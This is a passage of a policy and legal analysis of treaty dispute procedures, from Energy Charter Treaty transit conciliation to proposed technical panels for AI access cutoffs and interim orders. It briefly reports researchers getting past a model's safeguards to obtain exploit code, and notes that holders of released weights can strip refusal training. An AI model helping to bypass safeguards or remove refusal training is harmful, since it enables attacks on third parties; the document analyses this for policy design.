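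The same person therefore mediates for 90 days and, if that fails, imposes terms. This raises the problem critics see in dispute boards that both advise and decide, and it may be worse here because parties usually make settlement proposals to the conciliator, not directly to each other. The rules stop the parties from using those proposals as evidence in other proceedings, but a conciliator who has just heard what a state would accept can hardly forget it when setting the tariff. The Energy Charter Conference sees the design as useful because the prospect of an imposed decision gives both sides a reason to agree first.

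### From referral to interim terms

Suppose a transit state demands a higher fee for carrying gas, and the importing state refers the dispute to the Secretary General on Monday 4 January 2027. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the procedure runs as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to the Secretary General | | 4 January 2027 |
| Appointment of the conciliator | 30 days | 3 February 2027 |
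| Last day for most objections to competence | One week after notice of the appointment | 10 February 2027 |
| Interim decision, if the parties have not agreed | 90 days after the appointment | 4 May 2027 |
| Interim terms take effect | A date the conciliator chooses | 1 June 2027, for example |
| Interim terms lapse | 12 months later, unless the dispute ends sooner | 1 June 2028 |

The decision comes after 120 days. A challenge to the conciliator's competence or independence can delay it, and if the conciliator resigns or dies, the 90-day period pauses until a replacement arrives.

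The treaty is inconsistent about when the 12 months begin. They run from the decision in one paragraph and from the date the conciliator specifies in another. In 2015 the member governments added a rule that uses the conciliator's date. They also read the ban on interruption as lasting until the interim terms lapse, so in this example the transit state could not lawfully cut the gas for 514 days after the referral.

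A state cannot avoid conciliation by refusing to take part. The Secretary General appoints the only conciliator, and the interim terms bind the state even if it never replies. The conciliator also decides any objection to competence. The governments added this power in 2015 to avoid a long arbitration over whether conciliation could begin.

The treaty also prevents the importing state from prolonging the ban through repeated referrals. The Secretary General may refuse to appoint a conciliator if a dispute over the same transit has already been through the procedure without a settlement. Otherwise, the Energy Charter Conference explains, the sending or receiving country could resist reasonable demands indefinitely by raising new disputes. The Secretary General has to judge whether a dispute is really new, since a state could easily reword an old one.

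Unlike a FIDIC board's decision, the conciliator's terms lapse after 12 months even if the dispute continues, and the transit state may then close the pipeline. The parties can agree to extend the terms, but a transit state that is losing money on them has little reason to.

The rules are also vague about refunds. Suppose the pipeline carries 30 billion cubic metres of gas a year, the conciliator sets a fee of $32 per thousand cubic metres, and arbitrators later decide on $28. The importer will have overpaid by $120 million a year. In 2002 negotiators discussed requiring the parties to balance such differences, but did not adopt the rule. The Energy Charter Conference thinks that a final settlement or award can still require repayment with interest. The governments also discussed allowing appeals against manifestly unjust interim decisions, but rejected the idea as too complex and inefficient.

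A state that ignores the interim terms breaches the treaty, and the other state can start an arbitration under Article 27, the general clause on disputes between members. As in the Persero case, the winner then needs a second proceeding to enforce the result of the first.

### Ways around the ban

Before a state can impose conciliation on another, the parties must exhaust every relevant remedy that they or the companies involved had already agreed on. The Energy Charter Conference attributes this condition to industry, though the letter it quotes came from Ofgas, then the British gas regulator. Ofgas argued that pipeline operators and customers have a strong incentive to negotiate a commercial solution if outsiders do not intervene.

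The procedure could lose most of its speed because the parties must first exhaust the remedies they agreed earlier, and a gas contract often provides for arbitration, which can take years. The official commentary softens this rule. If the earlier agreement only provides for talks, holding them in good faith is enough. A state does not have to exhaust a remedy that the other side is blocking, for instance by refusing to appoint an arbitrator, and both sides can agree to skip the requirement. The ban on interruption appears to continue while the parties exhaust their remedies, so the delay mainly postpones any change in the price and hurts the importer less than it first seems to.

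A more serious difficulty is whether arbitration under Article 27 counts as one of the remedies to exhaust. The Energy Charter Conference thinks it does if the dispute concerns an obligation in Article 7, but not if it is only about price, quantity or quality. An importer complaining that the transit state has unlawfully closed the pipeline would then have to arbitrate before it could get a conciliator. Bamberger (2006), who chaired the legal advisory committee during the treaty negotiations, rejected this kind of reading in *Adjudicatory Aspects of Transit Dispute Conciliation Under the Energy Charter Treaty* because it could effectively nullify the conciliation procedure. He thought states could use conciliation and arbitration in parallel or one after the other, with the conciliator providing a temporary solution and the arbitrators a permanent one. His reading fits the purpose of the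 rule much better.

A contract or other agreement governing the transit can also allow interruption. Such a clause is reasonable if it covers maintenance or an explosion, but a transit state with enough bargaining power could insist on a right to stop the flow whenever it thinks it is underpaid.

Article 24 adds an exception for measures that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided they are not a disguised restriction on transit. Bamberger called the exception "largely self-judging", meaning that the state mostly decides for itself whether it applies. He also noted that the treaty does not specify when a state must raise the exception or whether the conciliator can rule on it. A host state that had suspended an AI service would rely on an exception like this one, and would prefer it without the ban on disguised restrictions.

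A transit state that cannot cut the flow might still be able to tax it heavily, because apart from rules against discrimination, the treaty does not restrict most tax measures.

The procedure also covers disputes that do not threaten the flow, and if the parties fail to agree within 90 days, the conciliator must set interim terms. Bamberger worried that this could draw a conciliator into a transit state's environmental or safety rules. In the early 2000s some governments proposed limiting the procedure to actual interruptions and reductions, but others doubted that this was consistent with the treaty, and the proposal failed. It is also unclear whom the interim terms bind. According to the official commentary, all members must observe them, but Bamberger thought it arguably unjust to bind a state that had no right to take part.

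### The gas cutoffs of 2006 and 2009

In early 1996, during a dispute over Ukraine's charges for the Druzhba oil pipeline, a Russian deputy minister reportedly threatened to invoke Article 7. Russia had good reason to favor the rule because its exports depended on other countries' pipelines. The Article 7 procedure played no part in a much larger dispute between the two countries ten years later.

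On 1 January 2006 Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, stopped supplying gas for Ukraine's own use. It had demanded $230 per thousand cubic metres, up from $50. The pipelines that supplied Ukraine also carried Russian gas to the rest of Europe, where several countries soon reported shortfalls. Russia accused Ukraine of taking gas meant for others, and Ukraine said it took only what it was entitled to. The Russian and Ukrainian companies reached a deal on 4 January.

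Gazprom again stopped supplying Ukraine on 1 January 2009, after a disagreement over debts and prices. On 7 January all Russian gas stopped crossing Ukraine and did not flow again until 20 January. Homes and factories in Bulgaria, Slovakia and the western Balkans went without gas. Ukraine said that Gazprom had stopped pumping, while Gazprom said that Ukraine had closed the pipelines.

The usual explanation for the treaty's absence is Russia's position under it. Russia had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and applied it provisionally. The treaty requires provisional application only as far as a signatory's constitution and laws allow, so other states could not be sure how much of Article 7 bound Russia. In November 2009 the tribunal in the Yukos cases, brought by former shareholders of a Russian oil company, held that the whole treaty had bound Russia. By then the crisis was over,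 and Russia had ended its provisional application the month before. Until 2015, the conciliation rules did not expressly open the procedure to states applying the treaty provisionally.

This explanation is incomplete, because the transit state, Ukraine, had ratified the treaty. If Ukraine closed the pipelines or took gas bound for Slovakia, the ban applied regardless of Russia's status. The importing countries were also members and could probably have referred the matter themselves.

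The ban in Article 7(6) binds only the state that energy passes through. Gazprom was acting as a supplier when it stopped selling gas to Ukraine, so that step would not have breached Article 7(6) even if Russia had been a full member of the treaty. The rule could apply only to what happened next to the gas meant for other countries.

The procedure was also too slow for either crisis. If an importer had referred the dispute on 1 January 2009, the Secretary General could have taken until 31 January to appoint a conciliator, 11 days after the gas returned. Interim terms would then have been due by 1 May. The ban applied without a conciliator, but without one nobody could say with authority who had broken it. The European Union, Russia and Ukraine instead agreed to send monitors to the pipeline stations. This was sensible because the urgent question was whether gas was entering and leaving the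 system, whereas a conciliator's main power is to set prices.

Another explanation, from the Energy Charter Conference, is that unclear wording about prior remedies and the scope of a dispute had inhibited use of the conciliation procedure. Gazprom and its Ukrainian counterpart Naftogaz had agreed to arbitration in Stockholm, so a state that asked for conciliation would have faced an argument about whether arbitration had to come first. This may have discouraged a referral, but clearer wording alone would not have produced a decision in midwinter.

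The most convincing explanation for why the rule did not prevent the cutoff on 1 January is that it covered transit states, not suppliers. Speed and the dispute over the facts probably mattered most during the two weeks without transit. An AI access guarantee modelled on Article 7(6) would have the same gap unless its drafters changed the wording, because a host state is usually the supplier. The nearest equivalent of a transit state would be a country whose data centres run another country's model for users in a third country.

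### Few signs of use since 2016

According to the official commentary, nobody had used the procedure as of June 2016, and no later use appears in the public record. That is not conclusive, because the proceedings are confidential and the Secretary General can announce a case only if the parties agree in writing. But the Secretary General must tell every member about a referral, so a case would be hard to keep secret for long.

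In 2010, the year after the second gas crisis, the governments began work on making the procedure more useful, and they amended the rules in 2015. They also created a voluntary early warning mechanism for energy emergencies. Stănescu recounts that negotiations on a separate transit protocol began after a decision in 1999, stopped in 2003, resumed in 2007 and ended without a result in 2011.

The treaty has since lost many of its most important members. Italy left in 2016, France, Germany and Poland in December 2023, the United Kingdom in April 2025 and the European Union in June 2025. Critics objected mainly that the treaty let investors in fossil fuels sue governments over climate policy, and transit was not the reason for the departures. The treaty continues to protect existing investments in a state for 20 years after that state leaves, but this does not obviously preserve the duties that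 states owe one another over transit.

The members adopted a modernised text in December 2024, and states that had not opted out began to apply it provisionally in September 2025. The new text narrows the protection for fossil fuel investments and revises the transit article. Transit countries such as Ukraine, Georgia and Türkiye were still members when the European Union left. However, the route involved in the 2006 and 2009 gas crises closed on 1 January 2025, when Ukraine let the contract for carrying Russian gas across its territory expire.

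### Azerbaijan v. Armenia

The tribunal hearing Azerbaijan's case against Armenia may be the first to rule on how the conciliation procedure relates to arbitration. Azerbaijan began the arbitration under Article 27 on 27 February 2023. Most of the case concerns energy resources in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, but Azerbaijan also claims that since December 1991 Armenia has interrupted the transit of gas through Armenian territory to Nakhchivan, which Armenia separates from the rest of Azerbaijan.

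The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on Bifurcation* (2025) sets out Armenia's four objections to Azerbaijan's claim under Article 7. Armenia argues that the two states had no dispute about Article 7 when Azerbaijan filed the case, that Azerbaijan did not genuinely try to negotiate, and that conciliation under Article 7(7) is mandatory and excludes arbitration. It also argues that there was no established transit to protect, because no gas was flowing when the treaty took effect between the two states in 1998. An AI access guarantee could raise the same problem if a host state cut the service before the guarantee came into force, or never provided the promised amount.

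Armenia says that a transit dispute must go to conciliation instead of arbitration. This conflicts with both earlier readings, since the official commentary would put arbitration first when the dispute is about an Article 7 obligation, and Bamberger would allow both procedures. Armenia can point out that Article 27 applies "except as otherwise provided in this Treaty". But if conciliation is exclusive, a state might never obtain a final ruling on whether another had unlawfully cut its supply, and it is unclear who would enforce the conciliator's interim terms. Bamberger's reading avoids both problems.

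On 13 February 2025 the tribunal agreed to decide Armenia's first three objections before the rest of the claim under Article 7. It considered the conciliation objection a narrow question of law that did not depend on the facts. It postponed the objection about established transit and refused an early ruling on Armenia's argument that Article 24 allowed it to protect its essential security, because that argument was in essence a defence on the merits. Armenia says it has discretion to decide what its security requires, limited only by good faith. The tribunal did not rule on this, but it observed that even when an exception is self-judging, parties can often still dispute when and in what circumstances a state invoked it.

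The hearing on the preliminary objections took place on 7 and 8 April 2026 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Tribunal Concludes Hearing*, 2026). No award appears to be public yet, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026) did not mention one in its July and August announcements. The tribunal may never decide the question, because in August 2025 the two governments initialled a peace agreement that would require them to drop their claims against each other within a month of its entry into force.

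By the time of that hearing, the case had gone on for more than 37 months without reaching the merits, whereas a conciliator's interim terms would have expired after 12 months. An importer relying on those terms while it waited for arbitrators could have lost its protection long before a ruling.

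## Which parts of an AI cutoff claim a technical panel could decide

A panel of engineers could decide whether a guaranteed AI service had fallen below the agreed level, and usually why. It could also assess much of the technical case for suspending the service on security grounds. Lawyers would have to say what the treaty allows, and a host state may refuse to let anyone judge its motives.

### Who decides disputes under existing proposals

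No published proposal appears to send disputes over AI access to a standing technical panel, so the design discussed here is inferred from construction dispute boards, expert determination clauses, and treaties on rivers and energy.

The most detailed clause on disputes comes from a draft treaty with a different purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt work on AI much smarter than people. A state worried about another's conduct would notify that state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, which the drafters thought too slow for AI. If the explanation did not resolve the matter, an Executive Council of governments would take over,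 with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body could collect documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution, but only the Council could find a violation.

The deadlines would suit a cutoff claim, but the Council is a poor fit because the United States and China are also the most likely host states, so one of them would often be judging itself. Inspectors can visit a suspected site only if the Council agrees by consensus, which presumably lets either country block a visit to its own data centres. Two of the inspection rules are still worth borrowing: the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection, and both governments must have approved the inspectors from lists prepared in advance.

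*International Agreements on AI Safety* mentions three other draft treaties, from the campaign group PauseAI, from Tolga Bilge, and from Miotti and Wasil. Each would create an international body, such as an agency or commission. Their main concern is dangerous AI, and a body that enforces limits on AI development would not necessarily be good at deciding whether one member had cut off another.

Proposals about access mostly focus on how to provide it. Woodward and Rogoyski want enforceable guarantees of continuity but do not say who would decide whether a host has broken one. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them internationally, which might leave any single host with less power.

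A more radical idea would make a panel unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes sharing a model through secure devices in other states so that nobody could withdraw it. But the host then could not withdraw the model even after finding a dangerous flaw, so it would probably share only models it was unlikely ever to suspend.

### An invented case

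Suppose a treaty guarantees a recipient state's public agencies at least 9 million completed requests a day. The agencies normally make 10 million, and all of them succeed. On 1 March 2027, only 4 million succeed. The host state says that the company running the service installed an urgent security fix because researchers had found a way to make the model write attack software.

| Question | Main evidence | Who should decide | Would a host state submit it? |
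|---|---|---|---|
| Did service fall below the agreed level? | Both sides' logs, and test requests | Engineers | Probably |
| What caused the fall? | Records of changes to the service, and experiments | Engineers | Probably, if they protect company secrets |
| Does the agreement permit suspension on this ground? | The treaty | Lawyers | Perhaps, to a tribunal |
| Was the security reason genuine? | The flaw, the fix, intelligence and internal discussions | Engineers for the flaw and the fix; perhaps a tribunal for the motive | Perhaps the flaw and the fix; probably not the motive |

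Engineers could measure the fall in completed requests within a day by comparing the two sides' logs and sending test requests from several countries. Defining a completed request is harder. When Anthropic's safeguards block a request to Fable 5, for instance, the company notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. A monitor that only checks whether an answer arrives would count that request as completed. If the treaty does not define the term, the panel can report the count under each definition and leave the choice to a tribunal, as Lord Neuberger suggested for experts who face an unresolved legal question.

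The cause takes longer to establish. In this example, the company's records show two changes on the morning of 1 March. One is a new filter that blocks 15 per cent of requests from every customer. The other is a limit of 4 million completed requests a day, which applies only to this recipient state. The engineers can work out the effect of each change separately by replaying a sample of old requests on a test system.

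| Changes in force | Completed requests a day | Shortfall against the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 million | None |
| Filter only | 8.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Limit only | 4 million | 5 million |
| Filter and limit | 4 million | 5 million |

The host state's explanation is true but accounts for little of the loss. If the company kept the filter and lifted the limit, 4.5 million of the missing 5 million requests would succeed again. But the recipient state cannot dismiss the filter as a pretext, because the filter alone takes the service below the guaranteed level.

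The host might reply that the limit is also a security measure, because attackers used accounts in the recipient state. Engineers can check this too, by looking for the attackers' accounts in the logs and determining whether the company could have closed them without restricting every hospital in the country.

Suppose the treaty allows suspension "to the extent necessary to correct a serious vulnerability". Engineers can say how much the flaw would help an attacker, but lawyers have to decide what "serious" and "necessary" mean. The panel can still proceed if it adopts a working interpretation, states it openly, and lets a tribunal correct it later, much as the judge in the Apache case allowed an expert to do.

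Engineers can answer only part of the question of whether the security reason was genuine. They can establish whether the flaw existed, whether the fix closed it, and whether a narrower fix was available. These findings do not prove what the host's officials were thinking, since officials may sincerely fear an attack on the basis of poor evidence, or cite a real flaw to gain leverage in a trade negotiation.

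### How far anybody can review a security reason

Between 2014 and 2016, Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory, and Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia defended the restrictions under Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Article XXI lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in circumstances that the article lists (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, 2019). These include war or another emergency in international relations.

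Russia argued that the WTO panel had no power to review its use of the security exception. The panel held that it had this power, in the first ruling of its kind, according to Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel divided the exception into parts and reviewed some more strictly than others.

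| Part of the security exception | How closely the WTO panel reviewed it |
|---|---|
| Whether an emergency existed | Fully, as a question of fact |
| What the state's essential security interests were | Lightly; the state mostly defines them, but in good faith and with enough detail to show that they are real |
| Whether the measure had anything to do with those interests | Lightly; the link must not be implausible |
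| Whether the measure was necessary | Not at all; the state decides |

The less an emergency resembles war, the more the state has to explain. Russia explained very little, but its conflict with Ukraine was so clearly an emergency that the WTO panel accepted the explanation and found its use of the security exception justified.

If a tribunal applied the same approach to the invented case, the new filter would easily pass, since it blocks the behaviour that caused the alarm. The limit might fail if attackers had used only a few accounts that the company could have closed, because it would then be hard to see how restricting every hospital protected anyone. Engineers can't decide whether a link is "implausible" in the legal sense, but they can supply most of the facts a tribunal needs to decide it.

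A host state might not accept even this much. A newly discovered software flaw is not obviously an emergency in international relations, so the host would probably ask for a broader exception with no list of circumstances. A tribunal would then have less to review. Article XXI also lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. A host with a similar right could accept review and then refuse to hand over the evidence.

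The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, might reject review altogether. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* notes that the United States was one of several governments that argued in their own WTO cases that each state decides for itself whether the exception applies.

A more modest procedure would be more likely to work. The panel would examine only the technical claims the host chose to rely on, and would report each one as confirmed, contradicted or unverified. A finding of "unverified" would not mean that the host had lied, but a host that wanted to use a technical excuse would have to show engineers enough evidence to support it.

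### What a panel could have found in June 2026

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was public from the first day, 12 June. But Anthropic left its other models running, so the size of a state's shortfall would have depended on how its guarantee was worded. A state promised "Fable 5" would have lost everything it was guaranteed, while one promised "a leading model" might have lost only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

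It is harder to say exactly when the promised access began and ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 9 June as the release date for both models, a week after the date Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give for European bodies' access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a temporary usage cap on some subscriptions, but customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services had to wait until Anthropic could reconnect them. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for a group of American organisations and was still discussing international partners with the government. An update on 1 July said that access to both models was restored but did not specify for whom. The main outage therefore lasted nineteen days, though some foreign users may have waited longer.

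The cause was also clear. The Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

A tribunal would have had more to consider if there had been a treaty to apply. For example, a guarantee might have required the host to publish its reasons. The government had not even published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared.

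Engineers could have helped most in assessing the security reason for the cutoff. The government acted after hearing of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

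This account partly reconciles the conflicting descriptions from June, because Fable 5 did write exploit code, but apparently nothing attackers could not get elsewhere. The evidence comes from the company that wanted its product back. But a panel with the report and access to the models could have repeated the tests within days. Anthropic had already made a rough comparison with GPT-5.5 when it announced the shutdown.

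If the panel had confirmed the result, it would have shown that the technical case for the order was weak, but not that officials acted in bad faith. Fable 5 was three days old, and they may have preferred to stop access first and investigate afterwards. Other evidence about their reasons is ambiguous. Bove reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which could refer to its safeguards or to something broader. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none were required to. His testimony suggests haste, but engineers are no better placed than anybody else to interpret it.

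A shared measure of how serious a bypass is would make such cases easier to decide. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could discover it. A treaty could permit suspension only above a certain score, which would turn part of a policy question into a technical one. But AI companies would be writing the test for their own products, so governments would want their own experts to approve it.

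### What a panel could find about the November 2026 chip rule

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a harder case for engineers. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

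Engineers could calculate whether a data centre exceeds the threshold. They could also decide whether two sites are "linked", which the rule defines as sharing resources, workloads and data as a single whole. But they might find no loss of service yet, because data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If an operator in Malaysia dropped a Chinese customer in December, the panel would have to decide how much of that decision was due to the rule and how much to the operator's own caution.

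The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain American-owned customers. If the United States had guaranteed Brazil a certain amount of computing power, a technical panel could count the chips that arrived. But the licence requirement would not shut down machines already running, and if no delivery was late yet, lawyers would have to decide whether the requirement itself breached the guarantee.

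Engineers could test even less of the security reason. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, the rule is meant to stop people getting around existing chip restrictions by using computers in third countries. Engineers could confirm that renting chips remotely gives a company much of the benefit of owning them, but not whether the United States is right to deny that benefit to Chinese companies. An American government seems very unlikely to submit that second question to anyone.

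### What a panel would need to decide within days

If a recipient state had brought a claim on the day of the June order, even the fastest established procedure would have produced a decision only after Fable 5 was available again.

| Procedure | Time to decide | Decision due | Days after Fable 5 returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adjudicator | 28 days | 10 July 2026 | 9 |
| FIDIC dispute board | 84 days | 4 September 2026 | 65 |
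| Energy Charter Treaty conciliator | 120 days | 10 October 2026 | 101 |

This comparison is slightly unfair, because the June outage ended quickly only after Anthropic and the government agreed on new safeguards. A cutoff between hostile governments could last for months, so a decision after 28 days would be valuable. With the chip rule's 90 days' notice, even a FIDIC board could decide before existing services had to stop. But hospitals and cyber-defence agencies can't count on notice.

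A panel could report sooner if it issued its findings separately. In the invented case, it might report on the level of service by 2 March, on the cause by 8 March, and on the flaw and the fix by 15 March, two weeks after the cutoff. These dates are guesses, but Anthropic's tests suggest they are not absurd for engineers who already have access to the models.

The members would have to be on call before anything went wrong, with substitutes in case one was ill or had a conflict of interest. Two engineers and a lawyer, as on the Eisenhower Tunnel, would be sensible. The lawyer could keep the procedure fair and make sure the engineers did not accidentally decide a legal question.

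The treaty would also have to define the service precisely, including which model answers, how many requests it completes, how quickly it responds, and what share of requests the safeguards may block. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's new filter stops more harmless requests during routine programming. Without an earlier measurement, nobody could say how much worse the service had become. The panel could establish a record of normal performance by running the same harmless test requests every day from the start of the agreement.

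Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days. If it deletes the data after that, a FIDIC board would lose most of the relevant records before its decision was due. A claim should therefore automatically stop the company from deleting relevant data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that an international body receive routine logs certifying how AI chips are used, as nuclear inspectors receive accounts of nuclear material, and investigate when something seems wrong. Similar logs for an access guarantee could omit the content of hospitals' requests, since times, model names and error codes would be enough to measure most failures.

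Permission to test the model may be the easiest requirement to overlook. The June order covered every foreign national, so a panel member from the recipient state or a neutral country could not have used Fable 5 to check whether the government's concern was justified. Exemptions are possible. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the letter of 26 June exempted a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The host state should exempt the panel's members in advance, and the exemption should survive a suspension.

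Secret intelligence is harder for a panel to check, because few governments would show it to a foreign engineer. As a compromise, the recipient state could choose one panel member from several of the host's citizens who already have security clearance. That member would read the secret material and tell the others only whether it supported the host's description of the flaw. The recipient state would be relying heavily on one person's honesty, but otherwise the panel could not verify that part of the host's case.

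## What a provisional order on AI access could require, and why a state might obey

Suppose a technical panel has found that a guaranteed AI service fell below the agreed level because the host state restricted it. A tribunal may need a year to decide whether the treaty allowed the restriction. Until then, the panel could order the host to restore the service, pay for the loss, or hand over something more valuable. Its choice should depend heavily on how much of the order a later ruling could undo.

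### Five orders, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

| Order | What the host recovers if the tribunal later rules for it | What it loses for good |
|---|---|---|
| Pay into a fund | The money, with interest | Very little |
| Supply substitute computing power | The machines, and usually payment for their use | The computing time, and control over what the recipient did with it |
| Keep the service at its previous level | Control, as soon as it closes the connection | Answers and code that the model has already produced |
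| Restore hosted access | Control, as soon as it closes the connection | The same, plus any damage done through the flaw that led to the suspension |
| Release escrowed weights | Nothing of value | Control of the model |

The orders that are easiest to reverse are not always the most useful. Money held in a fund is safe, but it does not help a hospital that needs the service today. If the fund pays out immediately so the hospital can buy another service, the host may have trouble getting the money back. Substitute computing power helps only if the recipient has an open model to run on it and people who can set it up.

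A government will probably find it easier to keep a service running than to restore it, although the two are technically much the same. While the service is still running, nobody has to reconnect anything, and officials have not yet announced that it is too dangerous to continue. The panel can act before the host cuts off the service only if the host gives notice, so a guarantee should require notice except in emergencies.

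### Why nobody can recall released weights

"Pay now, argue later" works because a contractor that has spent the employer's $10 million can still repay that amount from other funds. A transfer of a model's weights can't be reliably reversed, because the state that received them can keep a copy when it returns the file, and no inspector could prove that it hadn't kept one.

The company also loses its safeguards. While it runs the model, it can block an attacker's account, fix a flaw or shut the service down. But anyone who has the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) warns. If the tribunal later ruled for the host, it could award compensation, which a bank guarantee could secure, but that would not stop somebody from using the model to attack a third country.

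The danger fades with time, because an old model adds little once anybody can download a better one. A custodian could also run the model for the recipient without handing over the file. This is a form of hosted access, and it is much safer than a release because the custodian could end it if the host won.

### How sure a panel would have to be

Under the expected-loss test, complying first is better when *p*, the chance that the recipient is right, is greater than *C* / (*H* + *C*). *H* is the irrecoverable harm that the order would spare the recipient, and *C* is the host's irrecoverable loss if the host is right.

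Suppose that a year without the service costs the recipient's hospitals, banks and agencies $400 million that no award will restore. If the host restores access and later wins, it bears $50 million in costs. There is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody uses the flaw in an attack that does $5 billion of damage, which adds an expected loss of $50 million. *C* is therefore $100 million, and the panel needs to be only 20 per cent confident in the recipient's case. If the flaw is serious and the company has not fixed it, the chance of an attack might be 10 per cent. *C* would then be $550 million, and the panel would need to be 58 per cent confident.

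Released weights require an extra term. In this example, hosted access is dangerous mainly if the host was right about the flaw. Weights are dangerous whoever was right, because a thief or a rogue official could strip out the safeguards in either case. Let *D* be the expected harm to outsiders from the release. Releasing the weights is better than waiting when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C* + *D*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than (*C* + *D*) / (*H* + *C*). If *D* is bigger than *H*, no level of confidence is high enough.

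*H* is also smaller for weights. If the recipient needs three months to get the model running, the release prevents only nine months of harm, or $300 million.

| Order | *H* | *C* | *D* | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore access; minor flaw | $400 million | $100 million | | 20% |
| Restore access; serious flaw, not fixed | $400 million | $550 million | | 58% |
| Release the weights of an older model | $300 million | $200 million | $50 million | 50% |
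| Release the weights of a leading model | $300 million | $2 billion | $500 million | More than 100%, so never |

For the leading model, the panel would have to be 87 per cent confident even if *D* were zero, because the company would lose so much commercially.

Courts do not require a party to be probably right before they protect it temporarily, so a panel could order a host to restore access even when the host is probably right. *The LaGrand effect* (Saengkrai and Yüksel, 2026) lists the International Court of Justice's five conditions for provisional measures, the Court's term for interim measures. The Court must appear to have jurisdiction, the rights claimed must be plausible, the measures must relate to those rights, there must be a risk of irreparable harm, and that risk must be real and imminent. In recent cases the Court has usually wanted some evidence as well as a legal argument.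 A panel that acted on 20 per cent confidence would be applying a roughly similar standard, though it would also weigh the host's losses, which are not among the five conditions.

All the figures are invented, and *D* would be very hard to estimate in a real case. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster adds $1 billion to *D*, while a one-in-ten-thousand chance adds $100 million. Three engineers have no reliable way to tell which probability is right. The treaty would be safer if it let the panel order payments, computing power and hosted access, but left any release of weights to a tribunal's final decision.

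The best argument against this limit is that the test covers one dispute at a time and leaves out deterrence. A host that expects to lose its weights if it cuts off the service might never cut it off. But the threat works only if the host believes it, and a sensible panel would often refuse to carry it out. Automatic release would be more believable, but it would also make a mistake more likely to put a dangerous model in the wrong hands.

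### Who would carry out the order

If the panel orders the host state to act, the government has to instruct the company, and the country's own law may obstruct this. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the cases of Mexican nationals on death row whom it had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. But the Supreme Court held in another case that American courts were not bound by the International Court's reading of the treaty, and one of the men, José Medellín, was executed without the required review. Webb concludes in *Patience and Perseverance*, from this and similar cases, that a government's decision to comply is only a first step and that judges can undo it years later. A host state should therefore pass the necessary law before the guarantee takes effect.

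A custodian can avoid much of this problem because it already has its instructions. Suppose the company installs its model at a shared computing centre in a third country, under a contract that requires the operator to serve the recipient's most important agencies whenever the panel tells it to. If the main service stops, the panel notifies the operator, and the hospitals switch to the centre. The host government does not have to do anything, and it could stop the service only by interfering openly in another country.

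The centre does not need to replace the whole service. In the invented case with a guarantee of 9 million requests a day, 1 million a day might be enough for hospitals and cyber-defence agencies.

Still, the host keeps a good deal of influence. It could forbid the company to send updates, leaving the copy with flaws the company had fixed elsewhere. It could also threaten to cut off the centre's chip supply, or put pressure on the country where the centre is. If that country depends on the host for its defence, the centre might not resist for long.

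A fund is the simplest arrangement to run. The host deposits money with a bank when the guarantee begins, and the bank pays out on the panel's order. In the example above, $400 million would cover a year at about $1.1 million a day. This would prevent the host from withholding payment the way the Indonesian gas company did for years in the Persero case.

### What happens if the host refuses

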